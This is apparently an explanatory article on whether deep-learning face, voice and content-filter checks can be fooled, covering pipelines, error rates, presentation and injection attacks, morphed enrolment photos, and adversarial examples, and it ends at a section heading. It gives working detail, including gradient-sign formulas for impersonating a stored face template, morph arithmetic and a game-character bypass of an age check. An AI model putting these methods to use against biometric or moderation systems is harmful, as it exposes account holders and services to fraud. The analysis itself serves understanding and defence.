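# Can face and voice authentication and content filters built on deep learning be fooled by manipulated input?

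## How face, voice and content checks reach a decision

Biometric authentication automatically confirms who someone is from a bodily trait such as a face or voice. Content filtering automatically screens pictures, video and text for material that a service bans or the law forbids. Both now rely heavily on deep neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on large sets of examples until the outputs are right. Whether manipulated input can fool these checks depends on how they turn a picture or recording into a yes or no. The basic steps are nearly the same in every system. A network turns the input into numbers, further calculation reduces these to a score, and the system compares the score with a threshold, the value at which it switches from reject to accept or, in a filter, from allow to block.

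Phone unlocking is the most familiar use. *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* (2025), a survey article, describes the face as the dominant biometric on smartphones. Firms that open accounts remotely often ask applicants to photograph an identity document and take a selfie, then compare the two faces. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies products under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which cover both this use and ordinary logins. Some banks check the voices of customers who phone them. Social networks, file hosts and other online services screen what users upload.

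### One face login, step by step

Suppose a customer has enrolled her face with a bank and wants to log in from her phone. The usual pipeline for checking her face runs three separate networks in sequence (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*).

The phone's camera takes a picture, and many apps ask for another if the first is too dark or blurred. The first network, the detector, finds the face and marks a few landmarks on it. Ordinary software then crops the face and rotates and scales it to a standard position, so that head tilt and distance from the camera matter less. This step discards much of the original picture. In the pipeline of Le Roux and colleagues, the detector works on an image of 640 by 640 pixels, while the network that identifies the face receives only 112 by 112.

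Next comes liveness detection, the check that the sample comes from a live person who is present at the sensor and not, say, from a printed photograph. A second network gives the picture a liveness score, and a low score ends the login before any comparison takes place. Some products add a challenge, such as a request to turn the head. (Laboratories test this stage by trying out fakes on it, a subject for a later section.)

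The third network, the extractor, turns the cropped face into a template, also called an embedding, which in this pipeline is a list of 512 numbers. Engineers train the extractor on photographs of many people so that templates of the same person are close together and templates of different people are far apart. The extractor learns a general way to turn faces into templates, so the bank's customer doesn't need to be in the training photographs. The bank stores only the template made when she enrolled.

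The last step compares two lists of numbers, called templates. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for face images. At enrolment, the system uses an extractor *F* to compute the template *t* = *F*(*b*) from a face image *b* and stores it. At login, the system computes *F*(*b′*) from the new image *b′* and accepts if the distance between *F*(*b′*) and *t* is below a threshold. Most current systems scale every template to length 1 and use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. To get the cosine similarity of two templates of length 1, the system multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. The similarity is 1 when the templates are identical and 0 when they are at right angles, so a small distance means a high similarity.

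For example, if templates had three numbers instead of 512, a customer's stored template might be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and today's template (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. A stranger whose template is (0, 0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48 to the stored template. With a threshold of 0.7, the system accepts the customer and rejects the stranger.

The comparison uses only the templates, so any image whose template is close enough to *t* will pass, whether or not a person would see a likeness. The score can be interpreted only against a threshold. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two recent algorithms' scores for a pair of photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One algorithm returned 6803.72 and the other 0.4118, and both were strong matches on their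 own scales. The system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy, as Grother puts it.

### Voices on the telephone, and searches among many people

A voice check works like a face check, except for how the input is processed before it reaches the network. Software cuts the recording into short slices and measures how much energy each slice has at each frequency. A network condenses these measurements into a template, which the system compares with the stored one. Some systems require a fixed phrase, while others run in the background as the caller talks to an agent.

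Recognising a customer's voice is harder over the telephone. A traditional line carries only a band of roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, compression removes more detail, and handsets and background noise differ from call to call. The same customer's template therefore varies more than it would with a good microphone, and the bank has to either loosen its threshold or reject more customers. The bank also has no control over the caller's equipment. A phone app can control the camera, but a call centre receives only sound and has to judge from that whether a living person produced it. NIST's 2025 guideline on authentication does not allow voice comparison, but it permits face recognition if the system includes liveness detection (NIST uses the broader term "presentation attack detection"). The guideline is for US federal agencies, and a private bank may ignore it.

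The login above is verification, or one-to-one matching, in which the customer claims an account and the system tests that claim. In identification, or one-to-many search, the system compares a face with every template in a database, without a claimed identity. Modern algorithms do this very well. Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself among portraits of 12 million other people, and recent algorithms ranked it first when searching with photographs of him taken up to 17 years later, one of them in full profile. Police investigators usually review a ranked list of candidates from such a search. A system that works without human review again has to rely on a threshold, which must exclude millions of wrong candidates in a single search.

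### Two kinds of error

Any threshold allows two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Comparisons of different people mostly score low and comparisons of the same person mostly score high, but the two sets of scores overlap. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR because fewer strangers score above it, but it also raises the FNMR because more genuine users score below it. Reducing both rates at once requires a better algorithm or better pictures.

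The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a British test of one-to-many search for police use, with a database of about 180,000 images. With the match threshold at 2010, 5% of searches for people who were not in the database produced a match. At 7727 there were no false matches, but the system missed 5% of the people who were in the database. Between 3052 and 3981 it made neither error, because the two groups' scores did not overlap. That result is specific to this test, in which volunteers posed for mostly good photographs.

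Worse photographs lead to more false non-matches. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a vendor's summary of NIST's running benchmark as of October 2026, lists results at a fixed false match rate of 1 in 100,000. On police mugshots, the median developer's algorithm had a false non-match rate of 0.44%. When the comparison involved pictures from unattended kiosks, where people often look down or stand half out of the frame, the median was 13.17% and the best listed result was 3.34%. An operator with such a camera will feel strong pressure to loosen the threshold.

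For logins, NIST requires a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommends a false non-match rate (FNMR) below 5%. The earlier FMR requirement was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. Apple claims an FMR of about 1 in 1,000,000 for Face ID, a figure Grother cites together with Apple's warning that the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. The FMR also varies with where people are from. Grother's slides give rates for one algorithm at a fixed threshold, nominally set for an FMR of about 1 in 33,000. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from the same part of the world, the rates range from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550. NIST therefore requires an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, not just on average.

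All these figures are for zero-effort impostors, who present their own unaltered face or voice and hope for a false match. The FIDO Alliance warns that its similar measure, the false accept rate, gives no information about a dedicated attack. (The false accept rate counts whole login transactions, each of which may include several attempts, so it is not quite interchangeable with the FMR.) A good mask could defeat a system every time even if the system's FMR is very low. The FMR is best read as the minimum success rate for an attacker, since it is the rate achieved without any skill.

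How low that floor is depends on how the attacker distributes the tries across accounts. With an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and thirty independent tries at one account, the chance that all thirty fail is 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.997, so the chance of getting in is about 0.3%. Independence is a generous assumption that fits thirty different strangers better than one stranger trying thirty times, because one person's template hardly changes between tries. If the attacker instead makes a single try at each of a million accounts, the expected number of false matches is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or about 100.

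The usual safeguard, a cap on failed tries, works against an attacker who repeatedly tries one account, but not against one who tries many accounts once each. NIST lets a system that meets its liveness requirements accept ten consecutive failures before it must impose delays, and requires it to disable the biometric after at most 100. A hundred independent tries would together have only about a 1% chance of success. NIST's rule that a biometric may be used only with a physical device belonging to the user blocks the second attacker, who would need a million phones to try a million accounts. NIST also advises comparing faces on the user's device where possible, because a central server makes larger-scale attacks easier.

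False matches also add up in one-to-many search, which compares one face with many others. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, comparing a face with 12 million others would produce about 1,200 false matches. At 1 in a million, it would still produce about 12. Citing one-to-many results, the face-recognition vendor ROC has argued that even one-to-one benchmarks should start measuring at FMRs of 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million.

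### Two ways to filter content

A content filter has no account holder to compare an upload with. It can work in two ways, and many services use both.

To build a classifier, engineers train a network on examples that people have labelled as permitted or prohibited. The network learns to give a new picture or piece of text a score for each category, such as 0.93 for violence. If the score passes the threshold, the service blocks the item or sends it to a human reviewer. Liveness detection in the face login is also a classifier, with "live" and "fake" as its categories.

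Fingerprint matching looks for copies of material that someone has already identified. Software converts each known picture into a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone slightly edits the picture. The hashes programmers use to verify files don't work here because changing a single pixel changes them completely. With a 64-bit perceptual hash, a resized copy might differ from the original in two or three bits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about half. The service computes the hash of each upload and reports a match if few enough bits differ from those of a known picture. Some perceptual hashes come from neural networks and others from fixed formulas.

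Checking a picture against a list of known pictures is similar to comparing two face templates, in that the system reports a match when the distance between them falls below a threshold. A picture that is not on the list goes undetected, however flagrant it is. But a match is strong evidence, because unrelated pictures are seldom that close by accident. A classifier can flag new material, but it relies on resemblance to its training examples, and on a large service it makes many errors.

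Suppose a classifier checks a million uploads, of which 1,000 are illicit. It catches 95% of the illicit ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore finds 950 illicit uploads, misses 50, and raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. The error rates look good, but most flags are wrong because illicit uploads are rare. The middle row of the table shows this case. The other two rows use invented but plausible rates to show what a different threshold might do.

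| Illicit uploads caught | Innocent uploads flagged | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |

Going from the middle row to the bottom one catches 40 more illicit uploads but adds 39,960 false alarms, or 999 for each extra catch. A service that learns of material slipping past its filter therefore cannot simply lower the threshold. A bank can tolerate more false rejections because a wrongly rejected customer can try again or type a password, and NIST gives this as the reason operators usually favour a low FMR. If a filter blocks an innocent user's photograph, the user may get no second try, and may lose the account or be reported to the police. Services therefore often automatically block only uploads with very high scores and send those with middling scores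 to human reviewers, so the number of reviewers limits how low the threshold for review can go.

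## Kinds of input manipulation and the argument for concern

A zero-effort impostor changes nothing and relies on the system's ordinary errors. Anyone who wants better odds has to change the scene in front of the camera, the data that travels from the camera to the network, or the photograph on file. These methods differ in what the attacker needs, which check might stop them, and how good the evidence for them is, though people often call them all "spoofing" or "deepfakes".

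### The kinds and where they enter

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows or plays something to a sensor that is working properly. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define it as a presentation made "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system" (ISO/IEC (2023)). Attackers usually use a printed photo, a screen, a mask or a loudspeaker, but the definition also covers altered fingerprints and the body parts of dead people. The attacker may be an impostor, who wants to pass as someone else, or a concealer, who wants to avoid being recognised.

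In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and replaces its output. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), a draft for a new standard, describes this as replacing the captured sample with another before the system extracts features. The attacker needs partial control over the device, which is not hard to get when the device is the attacker's own phone or computer. NIST's *Glossary* defines the term more broadly to include any untrusted biometric information or media supplied to a program, such as a falsified picture of an identity document.

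Synthetic media are pictures, video or sound that software has generated or altered, and a deepfake is a synthetic likeness of a real person. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by calculation to make a model err without changing how a person would judge it. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) describes the typical case as the smallest change to a picture that alters the network's answer. A good deepfake of a bank's customer fools even her friends, whereas an adversarial example made for the same login may still look like the attacker to everyone while the network accepts it as the customer.

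A master sample is a face or voice that matches many enrolled people, so an attacker doesn't need a likeness of any particular victim. ISO/IEC (2025) list it as a vulnerability of biometric systems, under the name "synthesized wolf biometric samples" (a "wolf" is an impostor who matches unusually many people).

Ordinary edits, such as cropping, mirroring, recompressing or adding a caption, matter mostly for content filters. They are made without calculating which change would fool a model. A user who tries one crop after another until an upload goes through is still making ordinary edits, but once a program uses the filter's outputs to calculate each new change, the result is an adversarial example.

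Research papers use the terms for an attacker's aims inconsistently. Vakhshiteh and colleagues call hiding one's identity "dodging", while *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) calls it "obfuscation". "Evasion" often means any alteration of the input to a finished model, including impersonation. Here it means only getting prohibited content, or a face that someone is searching for, past a detector.

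### Morphed enrolment photographs

A morph blends photographs of two people into one picture that resembles both. Once someone submits the morph at enrolment, either person can pass with a live, unaltered face, so liveness detection at login does not catch the attack. The usual worry is that an accomplice with a clean record will use the morph to apply for a passport, and a wanted person will travel on it. The ISO/IEC standards on presentation attacks do not cover morphs.

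The earlier example with three numbers shows why this can work. The customer's template (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the stranger's (0, 0.6, 0.8) had a similarity of 0.48, well below the threshold of 0.7. The template halfway between them, rescaled to length 1, is about (0.35, 0.81, 0.46), and its similarity to each of the two is 0.86. With that template on file, the system accepts both people. If two templates have similarity *s*, the halfway template has similarity √((1 + *s*)/2) to each. For *s* = 0 this is still about 0.71, so at this threshold even two people whose templates have a similarity of 0 could share a document.

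This is the ideal case for the forger, because a real morph blends pictures rather than templates, and the network may not place the result halfway between the two people's templates. The operator can also raise the threshold, but this rejects more genuine users. A simpler remedy is to photograph applicants at the issuing office instead of accepting pictures they bring. ISO/IEC list insufficient control of enrolment as a separate vulnerability from fakes shown to the sensor.

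### How media are made and how they arrive

"Morph" and "deepfake" describe the content of an image or video, while "injection" describes its route into the system. An attack can therefore be both a deepfake and an injection, though either can occur without the other. NIST gives a morphed image as one of its examples of an injection attack, and its *Threats and Security Considerations* illustrates video injection with a deepfake. The ISO/IEC draft's own example is a deepfake video that replaces a webcam's picture. The draft distinguishes the injection method from the injection instrument, which is the media that the attacker delivers and may be unmodified, modified or wholly artificial.

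| What the attacker uses | Shown to a working camera | Fed in behind the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recording of the victim | Presentation attack, no deepfake | Injection attack, no deepfake |
| Deepfake of the victim | Presentation attack with a deepfake | Injection attack with a deepfake |
| Adversarial pattern | Presentation attack, for example with printed glasses | Injection attack with altered pixels |

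Defences follow the same division. A deepfake detector looks for traces of synthesis, so it will probably accept a genuine recording of the victim, whether it was shown to the camera or injected. A check for paper texture or screen glare finds nothing in an injected video, because no paper or screen was in front of the camera. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point about forged identity documents, and Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* criticises firms for relying on liveness checks to catch deepfakes, which is a different task. The ISO/IEC draft recommends defences against both the method and the instrument. This division also makes statistics on "deepfake attacks" hard to interpret, unless the publisher explains which cells of the table it counted.

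### Four hard cases

An identical twin who tries to unlock her sister's phone presents a live, unaltered face. She is a zero-effort impostor, but she is far more likely to succeed than a stranger, so the published false match rate doesn't describe her chances. If she means to deceive, her attempt arguably also meets the ISO/IEC definition of a presentation attack, which depends on the goal. That label would be of little use, because no liveness check could stop someone who is alive and present. ISO/IEC's 2025 list of vulnerabilities has a separate entry for similarity due to blood relationship.

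Whether heavy make-up counts as an attack depends on why the person wears it. A bride who logs in to her bank on her wedding day makes what the ISO/IEC standard calls a bona fide presentation. The same make-up on someone who wants to resemble the account holder, or to escape a police search, is a presentation attack. The camera may receive the same picture in both cases, and ISO/IEC acknowledge in a note that detection cannot infer a person's intent. If someone has computed the make-up pattern to fool a neural network, it is also an adversarial example.

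The ISO/IEC draft defines injection as any modification of a data flow, whereas an injection attack also requires interference with the biometric system. A user who runs a beauty filter between the camera and a bank's app, with no wish to pass as someone else, is therefore performing an injection but not an injection attack. The bank still has good reason to refuse the picture, since a face swap could arrive by the same route. A fifteen-year-old who uses the filter to look thirty for an age check is carrying out an attack.

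The last case is a video-game character shown to a facial age check. PinkNews' *Users claim Discord’s age verification test can be tricked* (2025) reports that on 25 July 2025, the day British rules requiring "robust" age checks took full effect, a user of the chat service Discord posted screenshots of a check that had apparently accepted such a character's face as his. PC Gamer's *Brits can get around Discord's age verification* reports that a journalist at the magazine then tried the trick and passed in about thirty seconds. The check asked for the mouth to open and close, and the game lets players change the character's expression. Gizmodo's *Death Stranding is helping UK users bypass age verification laws* adds that a reporter at The Verge got the same result. The trick is therefore confirmed for that product at that time, but nobody measured how often it worked.

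This was a presentation attack, because a real camera filmed a screen. The synthetic image was not an adversarial example, because it was ordinary game graphics that nobody had computed to fool the network. The attack was also not impersonation in the sense used here, since an age check does not compare the face with that of an enrolled person. The age estimate may even have been right, as the character has the likeness of an adult actor. But the system failed to detect that the camera was filming a screen instead of a living person, which anyone standing beside the user would have seen at once.

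### The argument in five premises

The case for concern about all these systems rests on five premises:

1. An input can move the score across the threshold while a person judges it otherwise.
2. An attacker can achieve this without inside knowledge of the system.
3. The manipulation survives the sensor, re-encoding and the other checks.
4. It pays better than the alternatives.
5. The defences in use leave a material success rate.

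One working example proves premise 1 for a given system. To refute it, a defender would need to prove that no change of a given kind moves the score across the threshold or, more realistically, to show a long record of capable testers who tried and failed. People who see only a deepfake video may accept it as readily as the network does, so for deepfakes the premise has to refer to a person who can see the whole scene, including who is holding the phone. This excludes the case of the twin, because even someone in the room could mistake her for her sister.

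Premise 2 is almost trivially true for a printed photograph, a deepfake or a cropped upload, since none of them requires any knowledge of the network. Whether it holds is a serious question only for calculated inputs. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. A black-box attacker can send the system many trial inputs, or can build the input on a different model and hope for transfer, the tendency of an input made to fool one model to fool another.

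*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could reach both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported black-box access. The attacks in eight of the eleven black-box papers it compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. Another 36.5% allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Few respondents worked in finance, so these figures are at best a rough guide to a bank's login. Premise 2 would fail for calculated inputs if those built on open models regularly failed against commercial products and limits on attempts kept attackers from searching for working inputs on the product itself.

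Many laboratory results are weakest on premise 3. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* that a faint pattern spread over a whole picture is hard to print and film accurately, and that a real attacker can change only the face, not the background. Researchers have therefore turned to stickers, glasses and light projected onto the face. The survey cites 26 studies that tested such methods in controlled laboratory settings, but only four that tested them on complete systems, such as phone unlocking, in uncontrolled settings. An attacker who injects the input avoids the camera but must get past checks on the data stream. An uploader faces no sensor, but the service may resize and recompress the file. Premise 3 would be false for any kind of manipulation that regularly failed once the whole system ran.

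Premise 4 requires more than Grosse and colleagues' observation that attackers act only if the benefit exceeds the cost, because attackers won't use even a profitable method if an easier one gives the same result. For account opening, NIST lists alternatives such as stolen documents, invented identities and tricking a legitimate applicant into completing the check. If fraud records showed that criminals relied on these and hardly ever on manipulated faces, the premise would be false for bank fraud. It could still hold elsewhere. For example, using the game character took half a minute, and the official alternatives were to scan a real face or an identity document.

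Premise 5 depends on what counts as material. A defence that stops 99.9% of attempts still lets through about 1,000 in a million, which matters if attempts are cheap and each success is worth a lot. The same defence would be excellent against fifty attempts a year. The best refutation would be independent tests in which skilled attackers with time and money almost never succeeded. Because a system can stop every fake by rejecting everyone, the tests would also have to use settings that genuine users can tolerate.

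If only premise 1 holds, the result is a fact about neural networks but doesn't threaten anyone's account. If premises 1 to 3 hold but premise 4 doesn't, the attack is feasible but ordinary criminals won't use it. A spy or stalker targeting one person still might, because profit matters less to them. If only premise 5 fails, there will be many attempts but few losses. Premises 4 and 5 also affect each other, because a stronger defence makes the attack more expensive.

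All five premises have to hold for the same kind of manipulation against the same kind of system. Popular versions of the argument tend to mix them up, taking premise 1 from adversarial examples, premise 2 from printed photographs and premise 4 from deepfake fraud, then concluding that criminals are using adversarial examples to steal from bank accounts. Evidence that criminals inject deepfakes supports concern about injected deepfakes, but gives almost no support for concern about calculated patterns on spectacles.

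### Grading the evidence

The evidence comes in five grades, which bear on different premises.

| Grade | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model in a laboratory | Premise 1, and premise 2 if the attack is black-box | Often no camera, liveness check or cap on tries |
| Commercial product tested by researchers | Premises 2 and 3 | Products change, and the test may cover only one part |
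| Journalist's demonstration | Premises 1 to 3, for one product at one time | No success rate, and failures rarely make the news |
| Recorded criminal attempts | That somebody thought premise 4 true | Counts include only the attempts that someone noticed |
| Confirmed success with loss | All five, for that case | Rare in public, and silent on how often it happens |

Later grades are closer to real harm but not more rigorous. A laboratory study reports the number of attempts and successes. The journalists who tried the game character reported a success but no success rate, so their result shows that the check could fail but not how often it did.

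Tests of commercial products differ in how much of the full system they include. Wang and colleagues describe studies in which researchers photographed people wearing adversarial glasses or stickers and sent the pictures to a company's online face-matching service, and others in which researchers tried to unlock a phone. The first kind of test leaves out the product's own camera and any liveness check that a bank would add.

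Crime records have their own bias. A firm that sells fraud detection can count the fakes its product caught but not the ones it missed, and it benefits commercially from reporting a large number. A successful impostor looks like a customer in the bank's log until somebody complains, and even then the bank may never learn whether the face check failed or the customer helped. A low number of confirmed losses is therefore only weak evidence that attacks fail, and a sharp rise in recorded attempts may partly reflect better detection.

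## Why a small change can reverse a network's decision

Premise 1 is hardest to believe for adversarial examples, because they barely change the picture. The usual explanation of how it can still be true starts with a model much simpler than a neural network.

### Many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel's value by a fixed weight and adds up the products. If *x* is the list of pixel values and *w* the list of weights, the score is *w*·*x*. Suppose an attacker who knows *w* can change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker brightens each pixel with a positive weight by ε and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by ε, which adds ε·sign(*w*) to *x*. These changes all raise the score, by a total of ε·Σ|*w*ᵢ|, or ε times the sum of the weights with their minus signs removed.

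If a picture has 10,000 pixels with values from 0 for black to 1 for white, and ε = 0.01, each pixel changes by less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture, which is very hard to see. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, each pixel adds only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, but 10,000 of them add 1.0. That is a large shift for this classifier, because its scores for pictures made of random pixels would have a standard deviation of only about 0.29.

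Random changes of the same size barely move the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth as far as with the calculated change. The calculated change's effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the random change's effect grows only with the square root of that number. The cropped face in the login described earlier has 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values each, or 37,632 numbers. For a linear score with equal-sized weights, a calculated change to that many numbers is about 194 times as effective as a random one. A system can therefore work well on grainy pictures and still fail on a calculated change no bigger than the grain.

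Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on altered ones. The alterations (ε = 0.25) were easy to see, but people could still read the digits, which are almost pure black and white.

The same arithmetic applies to sound, since a second of telephone speech typically consists of 8,000 numbers. It does not apply directly to text, because nobody can change a letter by 1%. An attacker has to replace whole characters or words, which a reader may notice.

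### The same method on a deep network

Researchers found that small changes could reverse a network's decision before they could explain why. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. They found such a change for every picture they tried, in every network they studied, and called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced one network's accuracy to 0%. The same network still got 51% of the digits right when random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable.

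That search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + ε·sign(∇ₓ*J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here θ is the network's weights, *y* is the correct answer and *J* is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, so it takes the place of *w* in the linear classifier. Engineers already use gradients in training to adjust the weights and lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to change the picture so that the loss rises.

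With ε = 0.25, this one step made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, ε = 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%. Later attacks take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each, while keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. The best known of these is projected gradient descent (PGD).

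A face login has no list of answers to choose from, only a template *t* on file, so the attacker needs a different goal. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, give a general formula in which the attacker maximises some difference between the outputs before and after the change. For impersonation, the attacker instead maximises the similarity to the chosen person:

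maximise cos(*F*(*x* + δ), *t*), with no entry of δ larger than ε

To pass as a customer, an attacker would change the picture *x* to increase the similarity between the extractor's output *F*(*x*) and the customer's template *t*. A first step would be δ = ε·sign(∇ₓcos(*F*(*x*), *t*)), where δ is the change to the picture and ε sets its size. The attacker does not have the stored template, but running a photograph of the customer through the same extractor should give one close to it. To avoid recognition, the attacker minimises the similarity to their own template instead.

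The stranger in the earlier example had a similarity of 0.48 to the customer, and the threshold was 0.7, so the change must add 0.22. If the similarity responds roughly linearly, the gain is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. With 37,632 numbers and ε = 0.01, an average absolute gradient of about 0.0006 would be enough. At that gradient, taking a single colour value from darkest to brightest would change the similarity by about 0.0006, if the linear estimate held over the whole range. This calculation assumes that the attacker can set every pixel, which is possible with an injected picture but not with a pattern worn on the face.

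### Why networks have this weakness

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" among the possible pictures, which random sampling would hardly ever find. Others blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues instead blamed the networks' near-linearity. They argued that engineers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, so many small changes add up in a network much as they do in a linear score. The evidence for this view is that simple linear models have the same weakness and that an attack that treats the network as linear usually works.

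*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation directly and found evidence against it. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and are exactly linear within each, so if the explanation were right, a picture and its gradient-sign counterpart should lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the path between them is significantly more non-linear than a path in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The result does rule out exact linearity, but the effects of many small pixel changes can still add up to a large change in the score, even if the score bends many times along the path, so long as most pixels keep pushing it in the same direction over a short distance.

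Another explanation is that the vulnerability comes from the training data, because small changes can reverse some of the features that help a network predict labels. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) credits this idea to Ilyas and colleagues (2019). Suppose that prohibited pictures in a filter's training set tend to have a faint texture, perhaps because many of them went through the same video software. People wouldn't notice the texture, but it helps predict the label, so the network learns to rely on it. An attacker can then remove the texture from a prohibited picture, or add the texture of permitted pictures, without visibly changing it.

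The two accounts are compatible. The first explains how small changes add up, and the second explains why they add up in directions that mean nothing to people. The second also explains why different networks make the same mistakes, since they have learned the same hidden features from similar data. It implies that removing the weakness will make a network less accurate on ordinary pictures, because the network will have to ignore features that help it classify them.

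### Attacking a network without seeing inside it

A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient, which requires the network's weights, but one alternative is to learn from the system's answers. If the system returns a score, the attacker can repeatedly alter the input and keep the changes that move the score the right way. A cropped face is made up of 37,632 numbers, and testing them one at a time would take that many queries. Better methods change many pixels at once, and most of those that Grosse and colleagues compared needed 100 to 1,000 queries. Some attacks work even if the system returns only "accept" or "reject", but each answer gives the attacker less information. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, consider both kinds of attack often infeasible in practice because they need so many queries.

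The other way, called transfer, is to alter an input until it fools a substitute model, then submit it just once to the real system. Szegedy and colleagues found that this sometimes works. When they altered images of digits to fool one small network, a second network with a similar design but fewer units misread 20.3% of them, whereas stronger random noise caused no errors. A third network with a different design misread only 2.7% of the altered digits.

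Whether an input that fools one network also fools another depends partly on the attacker's goal. According to the 2020 survey, Liu and colleagues (2017) found that examples meant to cause any error transfer easily between large image classifiers, but those meant to cause one particular error rarely cause it in the second model. A filter that answers only "permitted" or "prohibited" can make only one error on prohibited content, so any error is enough for an attacker who wants that content permitted. Impersonation requires a match with one person out of many, so transfer should help with it less, at least if face networks behave like the object classifiers in that study.

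Many early tests also made attacks easier by training the substitute and the target on the same data. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, noticed this problem when they tried to test commercial services and did not know what data to train a substitute on. For each of three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they built one dataset from Google's image search and another from Bing's. They trained 72 networks that differed in dataset, architecture (the network's internal design) and class balance (the proportions of the two classes in the training data). Seven calculated attacks and six simple edits, including blurring and colour inversion, gave about 13,000 tests. Each test used 300 pictures, and a change counted as a success if the network then misclassified the picture.

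Architecture made the largest difference, and most of the calculated attacks almost stopped working when the substitute and the target had different architectures. The simple edits, which need no substitute, did better than a calculated attack in 79 to 101 of the 336 comparisons for each task, mostly where the architectures differed. The one attack designed for transfer did best. On the hardest task, telling men from women, it succeeded nearly every time in four of the eight combinations of matching and mismatched conditions. Attacks transferred poorly on the easiest task, where the networks made hardly any ordinary errors.

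A mismatch in class balance could also greatly reduce transfer, while the effect of the dataset was smaller and varied by task. Pictures from the class that was rare in training were much easier to disguise than pictures from the common class, which is a weakness for any filter trained on few prohibited examples. Alecci and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were toy ones. They also allowed quite visible damage to the pictures, so their attackers had more freedom than someone who needs the change to go unnoticed.

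*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 240 networks and over 130,000 evaluations. Two common gradient attacks had success rates below 5% in about a quarter of the evaluations. The attack designed for transfer again did best on average.

Deepfake detectors may be an easier target. Serrano and colleagues attacked five of them with changes of at most 9/255 per pixel, about 3.5% of the brightness range, which they judged imperceptible. The detectors misclassified 99.6% of the pictures when the researchers ran PGD on the same detector to compute the changes, and 89.8% when they ran it on one with a different architecture. On pictures from a second dataset, the figures were 65.1% and 66.7%.

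Those last two figures have two limitations. All the detectors had trained on the first dataset, and the second supplied only the test pictures, so the experiment doesn't cover an attacker whose substitute learned from different data. The detectors were also worse on the second dataset before any attack, so the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked pictures that a detector gets wrong, may include some that it would have got wrong anyway. The 89.8% is better evidence, and it is high enough to make premise 2 plausible for this type of filter if an attacker can obtain similar training data. The training set used here is a standard public one.

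### Can training remove the weakness?

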